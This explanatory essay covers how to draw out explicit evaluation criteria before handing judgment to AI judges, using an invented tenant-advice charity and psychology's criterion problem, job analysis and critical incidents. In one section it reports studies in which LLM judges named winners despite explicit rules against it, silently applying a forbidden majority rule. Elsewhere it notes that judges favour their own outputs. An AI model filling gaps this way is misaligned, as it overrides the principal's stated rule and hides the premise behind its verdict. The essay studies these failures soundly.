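# Eliciting Explicit Evaluation Criteria Before Delegating Judgment to AI

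## What a principal hands over when an AI is asked to judge

Organisations now ask AI models to evaluate work such as school essays, job applications and other models' answers. A model needs criteria to do this, but the people who want the verdict often have little to give it beyond a phrase such as "high quality" or "well qualified", even though they can usually tell good work from bad when they see it. Eliciting evaluation criteria means drawing out what these people look for and writing it down as tests, ideally before the model starts. Examiners and employers faced the same task before AI, whenever one person had to judge on another's behalf.

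The *principal* is the person or organisation a judge acts for, and whose standard should govern the verdict. An *AI judge* is a model that scores, ranks or accepts work on a principal's behalf. Technical papers mostly use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and often mean only models that grade other models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) also uses it for models that apply a rubric or policy to human work, which fits the subject better. The *standard* is what the principal cares about in the work, whether or not anyone has stated it. A *criterion* is a stated test or measure for evaluating work, and a *rubric* is a set of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring it.

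Rubrics come from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say a rubric must state its criteria in natural language, make the relations among them explicit, and be divided into independent units that an evaluator can check separately and reproducibly. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions of the work, while a finer-grained atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. In the survey, a single overall mark, which educators call holistic, is more a forerunner of the rubric than a full example.

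### Two replies to one tenant

The running example is an invented legal-aid charity that answers emails from tenants. For years, volunteers drafted the replies and a senior adviser read them before they went out. She can rank two drafts almost immediately, but the only instruction she has ever given her staff is "be helpful and accurate". An AI system now writes the drafts, and the charity wants an AI judge to grade them so that she has to read only the doubtful ones.

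A tenant writes that she missed last month's rent and that her landlord has texted her to be out by Friday. She asks whether she has to leave. The system drafts two replies.

> Reply A: A landlord cannot lawfully end a tenancy by text message. He must give written notice in the proper form, wait for the notice period to run out, and then apply to the court for an order. Missed rent can be grounds for an order. You may be able to defend the claim, agree a repayment plan, or apply for help with the rent. We have attached our guide to the court process.

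> Reply B: You do not have to leave on Friday. Only a court can make you go, and a text message is not a court order. Keep the text, stay in the flat and hold on to your keys. If anyone tries to change the locks, ring us the same day. Please send us a photo of your tenancy agreement by Thursday, and we will deal with the missed rent then.

If the law where this charity works is as both replies describe it, both are accurate and both would help. The adviser picks Reply B within seconds. When pressed for a reason, she says "it talks to her", which is true but not much use to a grader. She also concedes that Reply A covers a repayment plan, which Reply B puts off, and that starting one this week might save the tenancy. For a tenant with three months' arrears and a court date, she would want Reply A or something close to it. Her ranking therefore involves a trade-off between completeness and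 directness that shifts with the tenant's situation, and the instruction includes none of this.

Real charities have gone further than this one. At Citizens Advice, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), supervisors review every answer that an AI tool drafts before advisers see it, so the unwritten standard stays with a person. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt-advice charity, wrote down goals for AI-drafted letters that record a client's advice. Its *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* lists an accurate record of the conversation, plain English, prioritised next steps and a reassuring tone. The goal of prioritised next steps would favour Reply B, but it wouldn't settle how far to mark that reply down for not mentioning repayment.

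### Applying, choosing and deciding

When the charity turns on its AI judge, it can hand over three different jobs.

The smallest task a principal can hand over is applying a criterion. If the adviser writes "the first sentence answers the tenant's question", the model only has to check whether each reply does so. Reply B passes, and Reply A fails because it opens with a general statement about landlords. Even this check is not purely mechanical. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested models from the Qwen3 family as judges with explicit criteria. The criteria let the models recognise that either of two responses could be better, depending on the criterion, but the models were still more accurate when the criterion favoured one response than when it favoured the other. The paper attributes this gap to crowd preferences that the models seem to have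 absorbed in training.

Letting a model choose the criterion gives it more authority than asking it to apply one, and a principal can do this without noticing. A model told to "be helpful and accurate" must decide what counts as helpful before it can grade anything. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the prompt is unstructured and the criteria stay implicit in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, which often leads to inconsistent judgments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks a model for the most qualified candidate in a stack of CVs. "Qualified" might mean productive, good for the team or able to lead. The model may pick whichever proxy is most salient and return a name, which the manager may take for an objective finding.

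However carefully a principal words a criterion, it will leave some cases open, and someone must decide them. Some are borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible contains passages that allude to such acts, and that a plain yes or no hides how doubtful the case is. A fuller definition can remove ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, but it helps much less with vagueness, where the meaning is clear and the boundary is not. Other cases are open because two criteria conflict, as completeness and directness do in the tenant's case.

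A principal may have good reason to let a model choose a criterion, apply it, and decide the hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to settle on one reading to be useful. The danger arises when the principal thinks the model is only applying a criterion when it is also doing the other two.

### Standards that nobody has written down

Part of the reason the adviser has never written her standard down is that it is what Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called tacit knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well while holding a mistaken theory of how she does it.

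Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as a face, by relying on its particulars, such as the set of the eyes. We are aware of the particulars through what they contribute to the whole, so we often cannot list them. Attending to them directly disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. He thought skilled recognition works the same way. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise it at the bedside. British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the composite still served only as one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, then recognised him in a film that showed him walking.

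Analysis is still useful, though Polanyi held that it is always incomplete. Studies of movement identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and he thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided that we then put it back together. He also observed that an instructor who defines a term must eventually point to examples, and the learner must work out what they have in common. Similarly, when a rubric requires a "reassuring" tone, the model must work out for itself which cases fit the word, and the adviser cannot tell from the word alone how the model will apply it. Judging quality is a central example. Polanyi called it connoisseurship, and Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his view that it "cannot ever be fully specified in terms of explicit rules".

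Some unwritten standards, though, are merely unstated rather than tacit. The adviser never lets a reply promise that the tenant will win in court. She has not told the AI judge this because nobody asked, and one question would elicit it.

Other parts of her standard are hard for her to put into words. She can tell which letter a frightened person will act on, but the best explanation she can give is "it talks to her." Asking her more questions may make matters worse, since people often misreport the standards they use. She will do better if she is asked to compare cases than if she is asked for principles.

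Some of the standard does not exist yet. The new system can reply in languages that the adviser cannot read, and she has never had to decide whether a fluent translation that blurs a legal term should rank above a stiff one that keeps it exact. An interviewer therefore has no settled view to uncover. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. On that view, an interviewer who asks her about translations is helping to form her answer, and a different phrasing might lead to a different one. The charity needs a named person to decide how such translations should be ranked.

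### Why the gaps matter before the judge starts work

AI judges are already part of routine work. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes the six criteria a team set for its public chatbot: groundedness in official guidance, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. An LLM judge and custom metrics evaluate the quality of the chatbot's answers, and human experts also review its conversations. To handle conflicts between criteria, the team decided that each new version should improve on at least one without compromising any other. Businesses commonly use LLM judges too, but seldom rely on them alone. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 AI agents in live or pilot use; 52% used an LLM as a judge, and 74% relied on human checks.

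Faults in AI grading can be hard to see at this volume. Massachusetts scores essays in its state tests on two criteria, the development of ideas and the conventions of standard English (Massachusetts DESE, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*). In 2025, an AI grading error gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The cause was a temporary technical fault unrelated to the criteria. The errors affected fewer than two essays in every thousand, spread across 145 districts, so a teacher looking at one class would have had little reason to suspect anything.

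Gaps in criteria are harder still to spot, because nothing malfunctions. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single way in a dozen words or fewer. The first passes the two criteria on content but fails the two on brevity and decisiveness, and the second does the reverse. If the content criteria carry weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A rubric without weights allows either result, so it can't support a verdict. The paper uses the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner anyway without declaring the extra premise.

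To see how often this happens, the researchers gave six openly available models exact results on five pass-or-fail criteria. They told the models to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and expressly forbade majority voting. All six models handled every clear case correctly. On 1,345 conflicts, where the right output was "underdetermined", they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. In 577 instances, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the pair, and all of those choices followed the forbidden majority rule.

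Those models ran without extended reasoning. In a related test with it switched on, violations fell to 2 in 9,720 judgments, so a capable model can follow a rule about conflicts if given one. When the rule was explicit, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, reading the responses themselves, named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left trade-offs unspecified, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it gave no premise that could justify the choice. Its own scores showed the conflict every time. The pairs were synthetic, and the output format changed along with the instruction, so these numbers do not measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary grading. They do show that even with a better model, the principal still has to decide how to handle trade-offs.

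Human graders fill gaps too, as the charity's volunteers did daily with "be helpful and accurate". But a volunteer who was unsure could ask, different volunteers leaned different ways, and the adviser read what they wrote. An AI judge removes most of these checks. If 30 replies a week depend on whether the judge prefers completeness or directness, one unexamined preference decides more than 1,500 of them a year, probably in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out. The adviser sees only the drafts that the judge flags, so a reply that wrongly passes goes straight to a tenant, who does not know that anyone graded it. Texas schools can at least ask for a rescore. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests to rescore the state's tests nearly tripled in a year as schools questioned computer-graded answers.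 According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now also use AI judges' verdicts to compare models, curate training data and supply the reward signal in training, so the way a judge fills a gap today can shape the next model's behaviour.

### Where the methods come from

Three bodies of work help people state their criteria before they delegate a judgment. One is job analysis, a family of procedures for finding out what a job involves and what doing it well requires. Psychologists developed it for hiring, training and appraisal, where they faced the reverse of the adviser's problem, because supervisors were sure which workers were good but vague about why. Its most useful technique is to ask people for specific episodes instead of adjectives. Psychologists in the same field also identified how criteria fail, either by omitting part of the standard (deficiency) or by including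 something that doesn't belong to it (contamination).

In preference elicitation, the principal compares options or answers selected questions, and an analyst infers the principal's values from the pattern of responses. This suits the adviser, who is good at ranking options but bad at explaining her rankings. The method still has the problem that some of her preferences may form only as she answers.

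Rubric design, the newest of the three as applied to language models, involves dividing a standard into written criteria, wording and weighting them, and checking that a model applies them as intended. This can be laborious. Each of the more than 1,200 realistic legal tasks in Harvey LAB has a hand-written rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which uses some of those tasks, starts from the observation that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. Even a carefully worded rubric will lack the adviser's rule about promising victory in court if nobody has asked her for it.

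## How a written criterion falls short of the standard behind it

One question would be enough to supply the missing rule about promising victory in court. But a rubric can depart from the adviser's standard in other ways too, and psychologists who study hiring and performance call the whole difficulty the criterion problem. For them, a predictor is a test that people take before starting a job, and a criterion is a later measure of how well they did the job, used to find out whether the test was any good. The charity's rubric plays the same role as their criterion. The charity will use the rubric's scores to decide which drafts go out, and may later use them to choose between two drafting systems or to see which volunteers need training. Any fault in the scores will affect all of those decisions.

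### Thorndike's ultimate criterion

The psychologist Robert L. Thorndike helped the US Army Air Forces choose pilots, navigators and bombardiers during the Second World War. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), he defined the *ultimate criterion* in 1949 as everything that a given kind of selection or training should finally achieve. He had already worked out the idea for aircrew in *Problems and Techniques* (1947), where he wrote that a bombardier's final goal might be to drop every bomb precisely on its target in combat. Even that goal was incomplete, because a bombardier also had to fire a gun.

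Psychologists can seldom measure such a goal. Because combat was far away and its records were patchy, they used what Thorndike called immediate criteria, such as passing primary flight school, and intermediate ones, such as ratings in advanced training. He counted even a superior's rating in a combat theatre as intermediate, since the real concern was how well a man fought. By the same reasoning, the adviser's own mark on a draft is an intermediate criterion. The charity wants tenants to understand their position and act in time, and the adviser could be wrong about which reply achieves that.

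No data can settle what the ultimate criterion should be. Thorndike held that people have to choose it on rational grounds, sometimes after "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching".

Wartime pilot selection also showed that a convenient criterion may measure little of the real goal. The Air Forces judged their selection tests by whether candidates finished training. To check the tests, they sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training with no aptitude requirement. By that criterion the tests were excellent. Every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed, against 23.9% in the highest, according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991). Navy psychologists, who had doubts about their own tests, then asked 2,872 combat pilots in the Pacific which men they would and would not want to fly with. None of the tests built to predict success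 in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree, and the Army's combat measures gave the same result.

That comparison has weaknesses. Men who reached combat had already passed selection and training, so their scores varied less, and a narrow range usually lowers a correlation. Nominations by comrades also measure skill imperfectly. Still, the Air Forces had almost no evidence that their tests predicted performance in combat, despite very good evidence that they predicted success in training.

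### Brogden and Taylor's four biases

In *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists had given the systematic study of criteria "little attention and less effort". They distinguished four biases, which *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), defines briefly.

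*Criterion deficiency* means that a written criterion leaves out part of the standard. Suppose a tenant writes that court papers arrived on Monday. The adviser would first check whether the reply warns the tenant of the deadline for answering them. If the rubric covers legal accuracy and a usable next step but not deadlines, a reply that never mentions the deadline can get full marks.

*Criterion contamination* occurs when something outside the standard affects the score. For example, an AI judge contaminates its scores with length if it gives longer replies higher marks regardless of their content. A grader's prior knowledge can also contaminate a score, as in SIOP's example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after hearing that the employee came top in a reasoning test. The charity could easily make this mistake when checking its AI judge. If the adviser sees the judge's mark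 before giving her own, the two marks will agree more than they should. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) describes similarly inflated agreement in studies where a model estimates depression from a diagnostic interview and researchers check the estimate against a clinician's score from the same interview.

Scale unit bias arises when equal steps on a scale do not represent equal differences in the work. On a five-point scale for legal accuracy, the charity might give 5 to a flawless reply, 4 to one that gets the name of a form slightly wrong, and 3 to one with an error that could lead to the tenant losing her home. Two replies that score 4 and 4 would then have the same average as two that score 5 and 3, even though only the second pair includes a dangerous reply.

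Brogden and Taylor's remaining bias, distortion, comes from combining the parts of a criterion with the wrong weights. This can happen even if nobody chooses the weights. Suppose the rubric has one item for legal accuracy and four for tone and layout, and the charity counts the items passed. Accuracy is then a fifth of the score, so a warm, tidy reply that misstates the law gets four out of five, while an accurate one that fails two tone items gets three. There are methods for setting weights deliberately, but the charity first has to notice that counting items gives each one equal weight.

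### The cost of one omission and one intrusion

Deficiency and contamination can occur in the same rubric, and a small calculation shows what each costs. Let the standard for a reply, U, be the sum of legal accuracy (a), a usable next step (b) and a clear warning of any deadline (c). The rubric score, R, includes a and b, leaves out c, and adds k, the length of the reply:

U = a + b + c

R = a + b + k

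If the four parts are independent and each has a variance of 1 across the replies, then U and R each have a variance of 3, because each has three parts. Only the parts they share add to their covariance, so a and b contribute 1 each and the covariance is 2. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which is 2/√(3 × 3), or about 0.67. The same steps give the result of each repair.

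| Rubric score | Covariance with U | Variance of the score | Correlation with U |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + k (original) | 2 | 3 | 2/√9 = 0.67 |
| a + b (length removed) | 2 | 2 | 2/√6 = 0.82 |
| a + b + c + k (deadline added, length kept) | 3 | 4 | 3/√12 = 0.87 |
| a + b + c (both repairs) | 3 | 3 | 3/√9 = 1.00 |

On these assumptions, adding the missing deadline item improves the rubric slightly more than removing the irrelevant length item. But once the variance of length, k, passes 1.5, removing length helps more. If some replies run to three lines and others to two pages, so that k has a variance of 4, the original rubric correlates with the standard at only 0.47. Adding the deadline item raises the correlation to 0.65, while removing length still raises it to 0.82.

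The result also depends on length and the deadline warning being independent. If long replies tend to include the warning, length partly stands in for the missing item. With a correlation of 0.5 between c and k, the faulty rubric reaches 0.83, and removing length without adding the warning makes it very slightly worse. If longer replies tend to leave the warning out, giving a correlation of −0.5, the faulty rubric drops to 0.50. A principal who removes an irrelevant item without adding what it stood in for can therefore end up with a worse rubric. Length is also an unreliable stand-in, because a writer seeking a higher score can make a reply longer without including the warning.

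Finally, the figures apply only to one set of replies. If every draft carries an equally clear deadline warning, c does not vary, and omitting it from the rubric does not affect the ranking. The omission starts to matter if the charity switches to a drafting system that sometimes leaves the warning out. A correlation also describes agreement across many replies, so a rubric with a correlation of 0.87 may still pass a reply that lets a tenant miss her hearing.

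### Errors that line up with the choice

How much an error matters depends largely on whether it is related to the decision the scores are used to make. The National Research Council, drawing on Brogden and Taylor, treats contamination and deficiency as most serious when the irrelevant influence or the omitted part, respectively, correlates with the predictors.

Suppose the charity uses the faulty rubric to compare two drafting systems, X and Y, which do equally well on accuracy and next steps. In the units of the calculation above, X's replies are longer by 1 on average, and Y's deadline warnings are better by 0.5. Y is therefore ahead by 0.5 under the standard, but the rubric puts X ahead by 1. Grading ten times as many drafts would only make the charity more confident in the wrong answer. Random errors in a judge's marks do less harm because they tend to average out. If the random error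 in each mark has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in a system's average over 100 drafts is only 0.1.

Thorndike made the same distinction between unreliability and irrelevance. Low reliability weakens every relationship in the data, but a researcher can compensate by collecting more data. Stable but irrelevant variation can make a worthless procedure look successful. He suggested that a vocabulary test might predict gunnery school grades well but be useless for choosing combat gunners. He also described flight schools that failed cadets at different rates. These differences only weaken the link between test scores and success if the cadets' scores are spread evenly across the schools. But when two schools use different training methods, a difference in strictness looks exactly like a difference between the methods.

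The same fault has appeared in research on AI agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to measure how often agents asserted something false, but the AI judge's labels covered any incompatible statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The size of this gap varied with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. A better judge would not have fixed the problem, because labels from three capable models reproduced the error when scored in the original way.

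Giving a skill the wrong weight can also make a criterion unfair to some groups of people. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, explains that too much weight disadvantages the group that has less of the skill, while too little disadvantages the group that has more. If the charity used its scores to decide which volunteers may write unsupervised, a rubric that overvalued polished English would hold back people who write in a second language, and one that undervalued housing law would hold back the volunteers who knew it best.

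### Hands-on tests for soldiers

In the 1980s the US armed services tried to move their criterion closer to the job. They had traditionally checked the ASVAB, their written aptitude test for recruits, against training results, which were credible, fairly reliable and easy to get. The National Research Council uses training grades to illustrate the two main faults of a criterion. The grades came largely from written tests, so they probably depended on verbal ability more than the job did (contamination). They could also leave out how well recruits handled equipment (deficiency).

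The military services' Job Performance Measurement Project developed about 16 kinds of measure. Researchers compared the cheaper ones with a benchmark, the hands-on test, in which an examiner watches a soldier carry out tasks from the job. Across nine Army jobs, hands-on scores had correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 with written tests of job knowledge, 0.14 to 0.58 with tests of what the training school had taught, and only 0.18 to 0.28 with ratings of job performance.

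Scores on the services' general qualifying test for enlistment, which is derived from the ASVAB, correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs studied. The median correlation was 0.26, or 0.38 after correcting for the narrow range of people allowed to enlist. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs that allowed the comparison, however, aptitude scores predicted results on the written job-knowledge test better than results on the hands-on test. The council had expected this because the aptitude and job-knowledge tests were both multiple-choice, so whatever helps people on such tests in general would raise scores on both. An AI judge might overrate an AI system's drafts for a similar reason, since studies have found that models tend to prefer their own outputs.

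For Marine riflemen, the hands-on total gave 60% of the weight to a core of twelve basic infantry tasks, 25% to live rifle fire and 15% to more advanced versions of two core tasks. Experts set the weights by judging how important each task was to the job. The table gives some of the tasks. Reliability here means test-retest reliability, the agreement between scores when the same men take the test twice. Aptitude is the ASVAB composite used to assign recruits to infantry jobs.

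| Task | Weight | Reliability | Correlation with hands-on total | Correlation with aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | 3 (core) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Tactical measures | 3 (core) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Communications | 2.5 (core) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Squad automatic weapon | 2.5 (core) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Light antitank weapon | 1 (core) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Hand grenades | 1 (core) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
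| Live rifle fire | 25% of total | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Even this expensive benchmark had weaknesses. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. The squad automatic weapon test had a reliability of 0.20, so it could not correlate above 0.45 even with a perfect measure of a rifleman's quality. The stated weights also did not determine how much each task contributed in practice. Hand grenades and the light antitank weapon had the same weight, but scores on the antitank weapon, the more reliable test, correlated far more strongly with the total.

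The weights also affected how well the recruits' test, the ASVAB, appeared to predict performance. Land navigation correlated with aptitude at 0.51 and live fire at 0.13, so more weight on navigation would have made the ASVAB look like a better predictor, and more weight on shooting a worse one. The council argued that someone has to examine what the total measures before treating it as a benchmark, though it did not suggest that the weights were wrong.

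Hands-on tests can also be deficient if they cover a small or untypical part of the job. Ratings correlated poorly with these tests, but may have reflected effort, leadership and discipline, which the services also valued. Gottfredson adds that a test built from a list of separate tasks tends to miss how people handle them together, such as juggling several at once or recovering from an interruption. Test builders also sometimes drop rare tasks without first asking how critical they are. The charity could repeat both mistakes. If it grades each reply alone, it won't notice that the third email to a tenant contradicts the first. A rubric based on an ordinary week's correspondence may have no item for emergencies, such as a tenant whose landlord is changing the locks.

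### With no ultimate criterion to compare

The calculation above treated U as measurable. If the charity could measure it for every reply, it would not need a rubric. Gottfredson puts this near the centre of the criterion problem, since psychologists can check a predictor against a criterion but generally have nothing "ultimate" to check the criterion against. Any candidate also needs checking. Even whether the tenant kept her home is an imperfect test of the charity's letter, because it also depends on the landlord, the court and her income, and the charity may not find out for months. A sceptic could conclude that "deficient" and "contaminated" are meaningless, because nobody can show what a rubric lacks without having the complete standard.

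People can find an omission in a rubric without knowing the complete standard behind it. If a reply gets full marks on a charity's rubric but an adviser refuses to send it because it leaves out the date of the hearing, the charity has learned that its rubric is deficient.

Work on construct validity gives a fuller answer. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, here, the helpfulness of a letter. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed studying construct validity when no available criterion adequately defines the quality. Messick (1993), in *Foundations of Validity*, rejected treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate, interchangeable types. He argued for a single concept that also covers the values behind a score's interpretation and the social consequences of using it. Binning and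 Barrett (1989) applied similar reasoning to personnel decisions. They separated the inferences that connect a test, a measure of performance and the performance itself, each of which needs evidence. On their account, the claim that a criterion reflects good work is as much a hypothesis as the claim that a test predicts the criterion.

For the charity, this replaces a question it cannot answer with several it can. If the score reflects the quality of the advice, adding a paragraph of polite padding should leave it unchanged, and deleting the deadline should lower it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these checks into two measures for AI judges. Invariance measures how well a verdict holds steady under edits that do not affect the quality in question, and sensitivity measures how well it responds to small edits that do. Among judges with high invariance,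 the scores were 0.945 for invariance and only 0.319 for sensitivity. Such a judge would do well if the charity tested only for contamination, but it was steady partly because it missed changes that mattered.

The charity can also compare its scores with other imperfect evidence, such as the adviser's rankings or the number of tenants who write back to ask what they should do. Thorndike recommended this for intermediate criteria. When two of them correlate highly, each strengthens the case for the other, and when they don't, one or both are doubtful unless they measure different aspects of the work. The comparison is less useful if the two share a fault, as the military's written tests did. Human opinion can also share a fault with the scores. Chen, Chen and their co-authors found that models reading only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench,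 a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers, so an AI judge could agree with those voters about two times in three without assessing substance.

Checks of this kind establish what a rubric measures. Gottfredson distinguishes this from relevance, which is whether what it measures serves the organisation's goals, and she regards relevance as the ultimate concern. She argues that without a direct measure of an organisation's success, people have to judge relevance from their theories of how the work contributes to that success. The charity might gather excellent evidence that its rubric measures how quickly a tenant could act on a reply, but its staff would still have to decide whether they value that more than a full account of the tenant's options. They may change their minds once they see which letters score well.

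## Building criteria from reported cases of good and bad work

The charity's staff could argue about relevance more usefully if they had a record of which letters had helped tenants and which had failed them. Psychologists collect such records as part of job analysis. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) cites estimates that large organisations each spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on job analysis. An analyst may ask what workers do, what knowledge and abilities they need, or what separates good performance from bad. The answers can come from the workers, their supervisors or an outside observer.

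### Task inventories and critical incidents

A task inventory is a list of the things people do in a job, usually with ratings of how much time each one takes and how important it is. *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) describes one for the US Army's civilian first-level supervisors. Researchers drafted a list from earlier studies, official documents and interviews, and 427 supervisors corrected it in 68 workshops. The final version had 226 tasks in 11 groups, including safety, staffing and budgeting. The researchers sent it to 4,400 supervisors around the world, and 2,764 of them rated the tasks for time and importance.

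An inventory of tasks helps to show what a rubric has left out. If the charity made one, it would list tasks such as "explain the court process", "check the date on the notice" and "ask for the tenancy agreement", and the charity could check the rubric against it. But an inventory does not show what doing a task well involves. Reply A and Reply B would get the same tick for explaining the tenant's rights, although the adviser prefers Reply B. Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann, in *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*, also report the criticism that task-based methods break work into fragments and tend to reduce a worker's role to a series of unrelated functions.

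A *critical incident* is a report of one specific piece of behaviour that clearly helped or harmed the aim of the work. A supervisor describing an incident has to say what somebody did, rather than rely on a word like "conscientious". Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues recommend the method for jobs with a flexible or undefinable number of correct ways to behave. Writing advice letters fits that description, but a checklist would be enough for copying a tenant's details onto a court form.

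### Flanagan's five steps

The psychologist John Flanagan (1954) set out the method in *The critical incident technique*. It grew out of the wartime aviation programme in which Thorndike also worked, where Flanagan's team asked combat veterans to report incidents that significantly helped or harmed their missions. In one study, they asked pilots to recall a time when they had felt disoriented or dizzy in combat, and to describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on. According to Woolsey's (1986) guide for counselling researchers, *The Critical Incident Technique*, the resulting lists were more useful for selection and training than the vague descriptions they replaced. The technique's two principles are that factual reports of behaviour are better than opinions based on general impressions, and that only behaviour that made a significant difference should count.

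The first step is to state the activity's aim. This is hard to do well, because the people who report incidents will use the statement to decide which ones to mention. Woolsey wanted to study close friendships and family ties between people of the same sex, and experts told her that the purpose of such ties was "social support". She found that too vague to use, so she asked people for times when something had significantly strengthened or deepened the bond. She also mentions a study of grief counselling in which experts could not agree whether the aim was "recovery" or "progress". The charity would face a similar choice. If it asks for letters that "gave good advice", it will hear about legal accuracy, but if it asks for letters that "helped a tenant understand her position and act in time", it will also hear about accurate letters that nobody acted on.

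Next the analyst decides who will report and on what. Anyone who knows the activity and saw the incident first-hand can report, even on their own actions. The range of observers matters more than their number, since the purpose is to cover the whole activity, not to estimate percentages. For the charity, that means asking a few tenants and the solicitor who meets them at court as well as the volunteers. Recent incidents are better, though Woolsey accepted old ones that people still remembered in detail. Flanagan held that a full and precise account can be taken as accurate, while a vague one may be partly wrong. This test is rough, since people can also be precise about things they misremember.

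The accounts usually come from interviews. Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues list what each account should contain: the circumstances beforehand, what the person did and why it worked or failed, the result, and whether the person had control over that result. Without the last item, a good letter can be counted as bad work when a bad judge caused the poor result.

Flanagan also told analysts to count the new kinds of behaviour that each batch of incidents adds to the list, and to stop collecting when 100 more incidents add only two or three. This may take from 100 to 4,000 incidents, depending on the complexity of the work. Woolsey planned to interview 80 people but stopped at 70 because the repetition was obvious. Not every project reaches that point. *The "Critical Incidents" Technique Applied to Medical Education* describes a project whose staff interviewed only 24 practising physicians about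 good and bad medicine. The 223 usable incidents they collected could not include every circumstance that students would meet as doctors.

How soon the stopping rule is met depends on choices the analyst has already made. Broad categories meet it sooner than narrow ones, because almost any incident will fit under "communicates well". And if all the observers are volunteers who draft letters, they will start repeating themselves before anyone has mentioned what a tenant notices when she opens a letter.

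The fourth step is to sort the incidents into categories, which Woolsey calls the most difficult and frustrating part of the method. The analyst first chooses a frame of reference based on the intended use, so the same incidents may need different categories for training than for grading. Then the analyst groups incidents that seem to belong together, names the groups, and often starts again. Woolsey threw out her first attempt because the categories weren't rich or distinct enough. Flanagan admitted that the process was unavoidably subjective.

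Finally, the analyst decides how general the categories should be and reports them. "Communicates clearly" covers many incidents but gives a grader little guidance. "Gives the deadline before the explanation" is much easier to apply, but a rubric written entirely at that level could run to hundreds of lines. The report should also describe the observers, because the findings apply only to work like the work they knew.

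### Sorting the incidents back again

The categories one analyst sorts incidents into may make sense only to that analyst. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced a check called *retranslation*, by analogy with translating a text into another language and having someone else translate it back. A new group of experts receives the category definitions and the unsorted incidents. Each expert assigns every incident to a category and rates how good or bad the behaviour was. An incident is kept if the experts mostly agree on both.

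The surviving incidents then become anchors, or descriptions attached to points on a rating scale. On an ordinary scale for "leadership", the rater marks a point between "poor" and "good" and decides what those words mean. On a *behaviourally anchored rating scale*, descriptions of conduct define the points. An example in the Army's training handout rates supervisors on consideration for subordinates. At the low end, the supervisor refuses to help with problems and often fails to pass on important information. In the middle, he helps in most situations. At the top, he takes extra steps to help and always passes information on.

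### The Army's 841 incidents

Sadacca and colleagues used the whole procedure to build scales for rating the Army's civilian supervisors. The Army was developing tests for choosing them and needed a criterion to check the tests against. The standard rating forms were of little use because most supervisors scored near the top.

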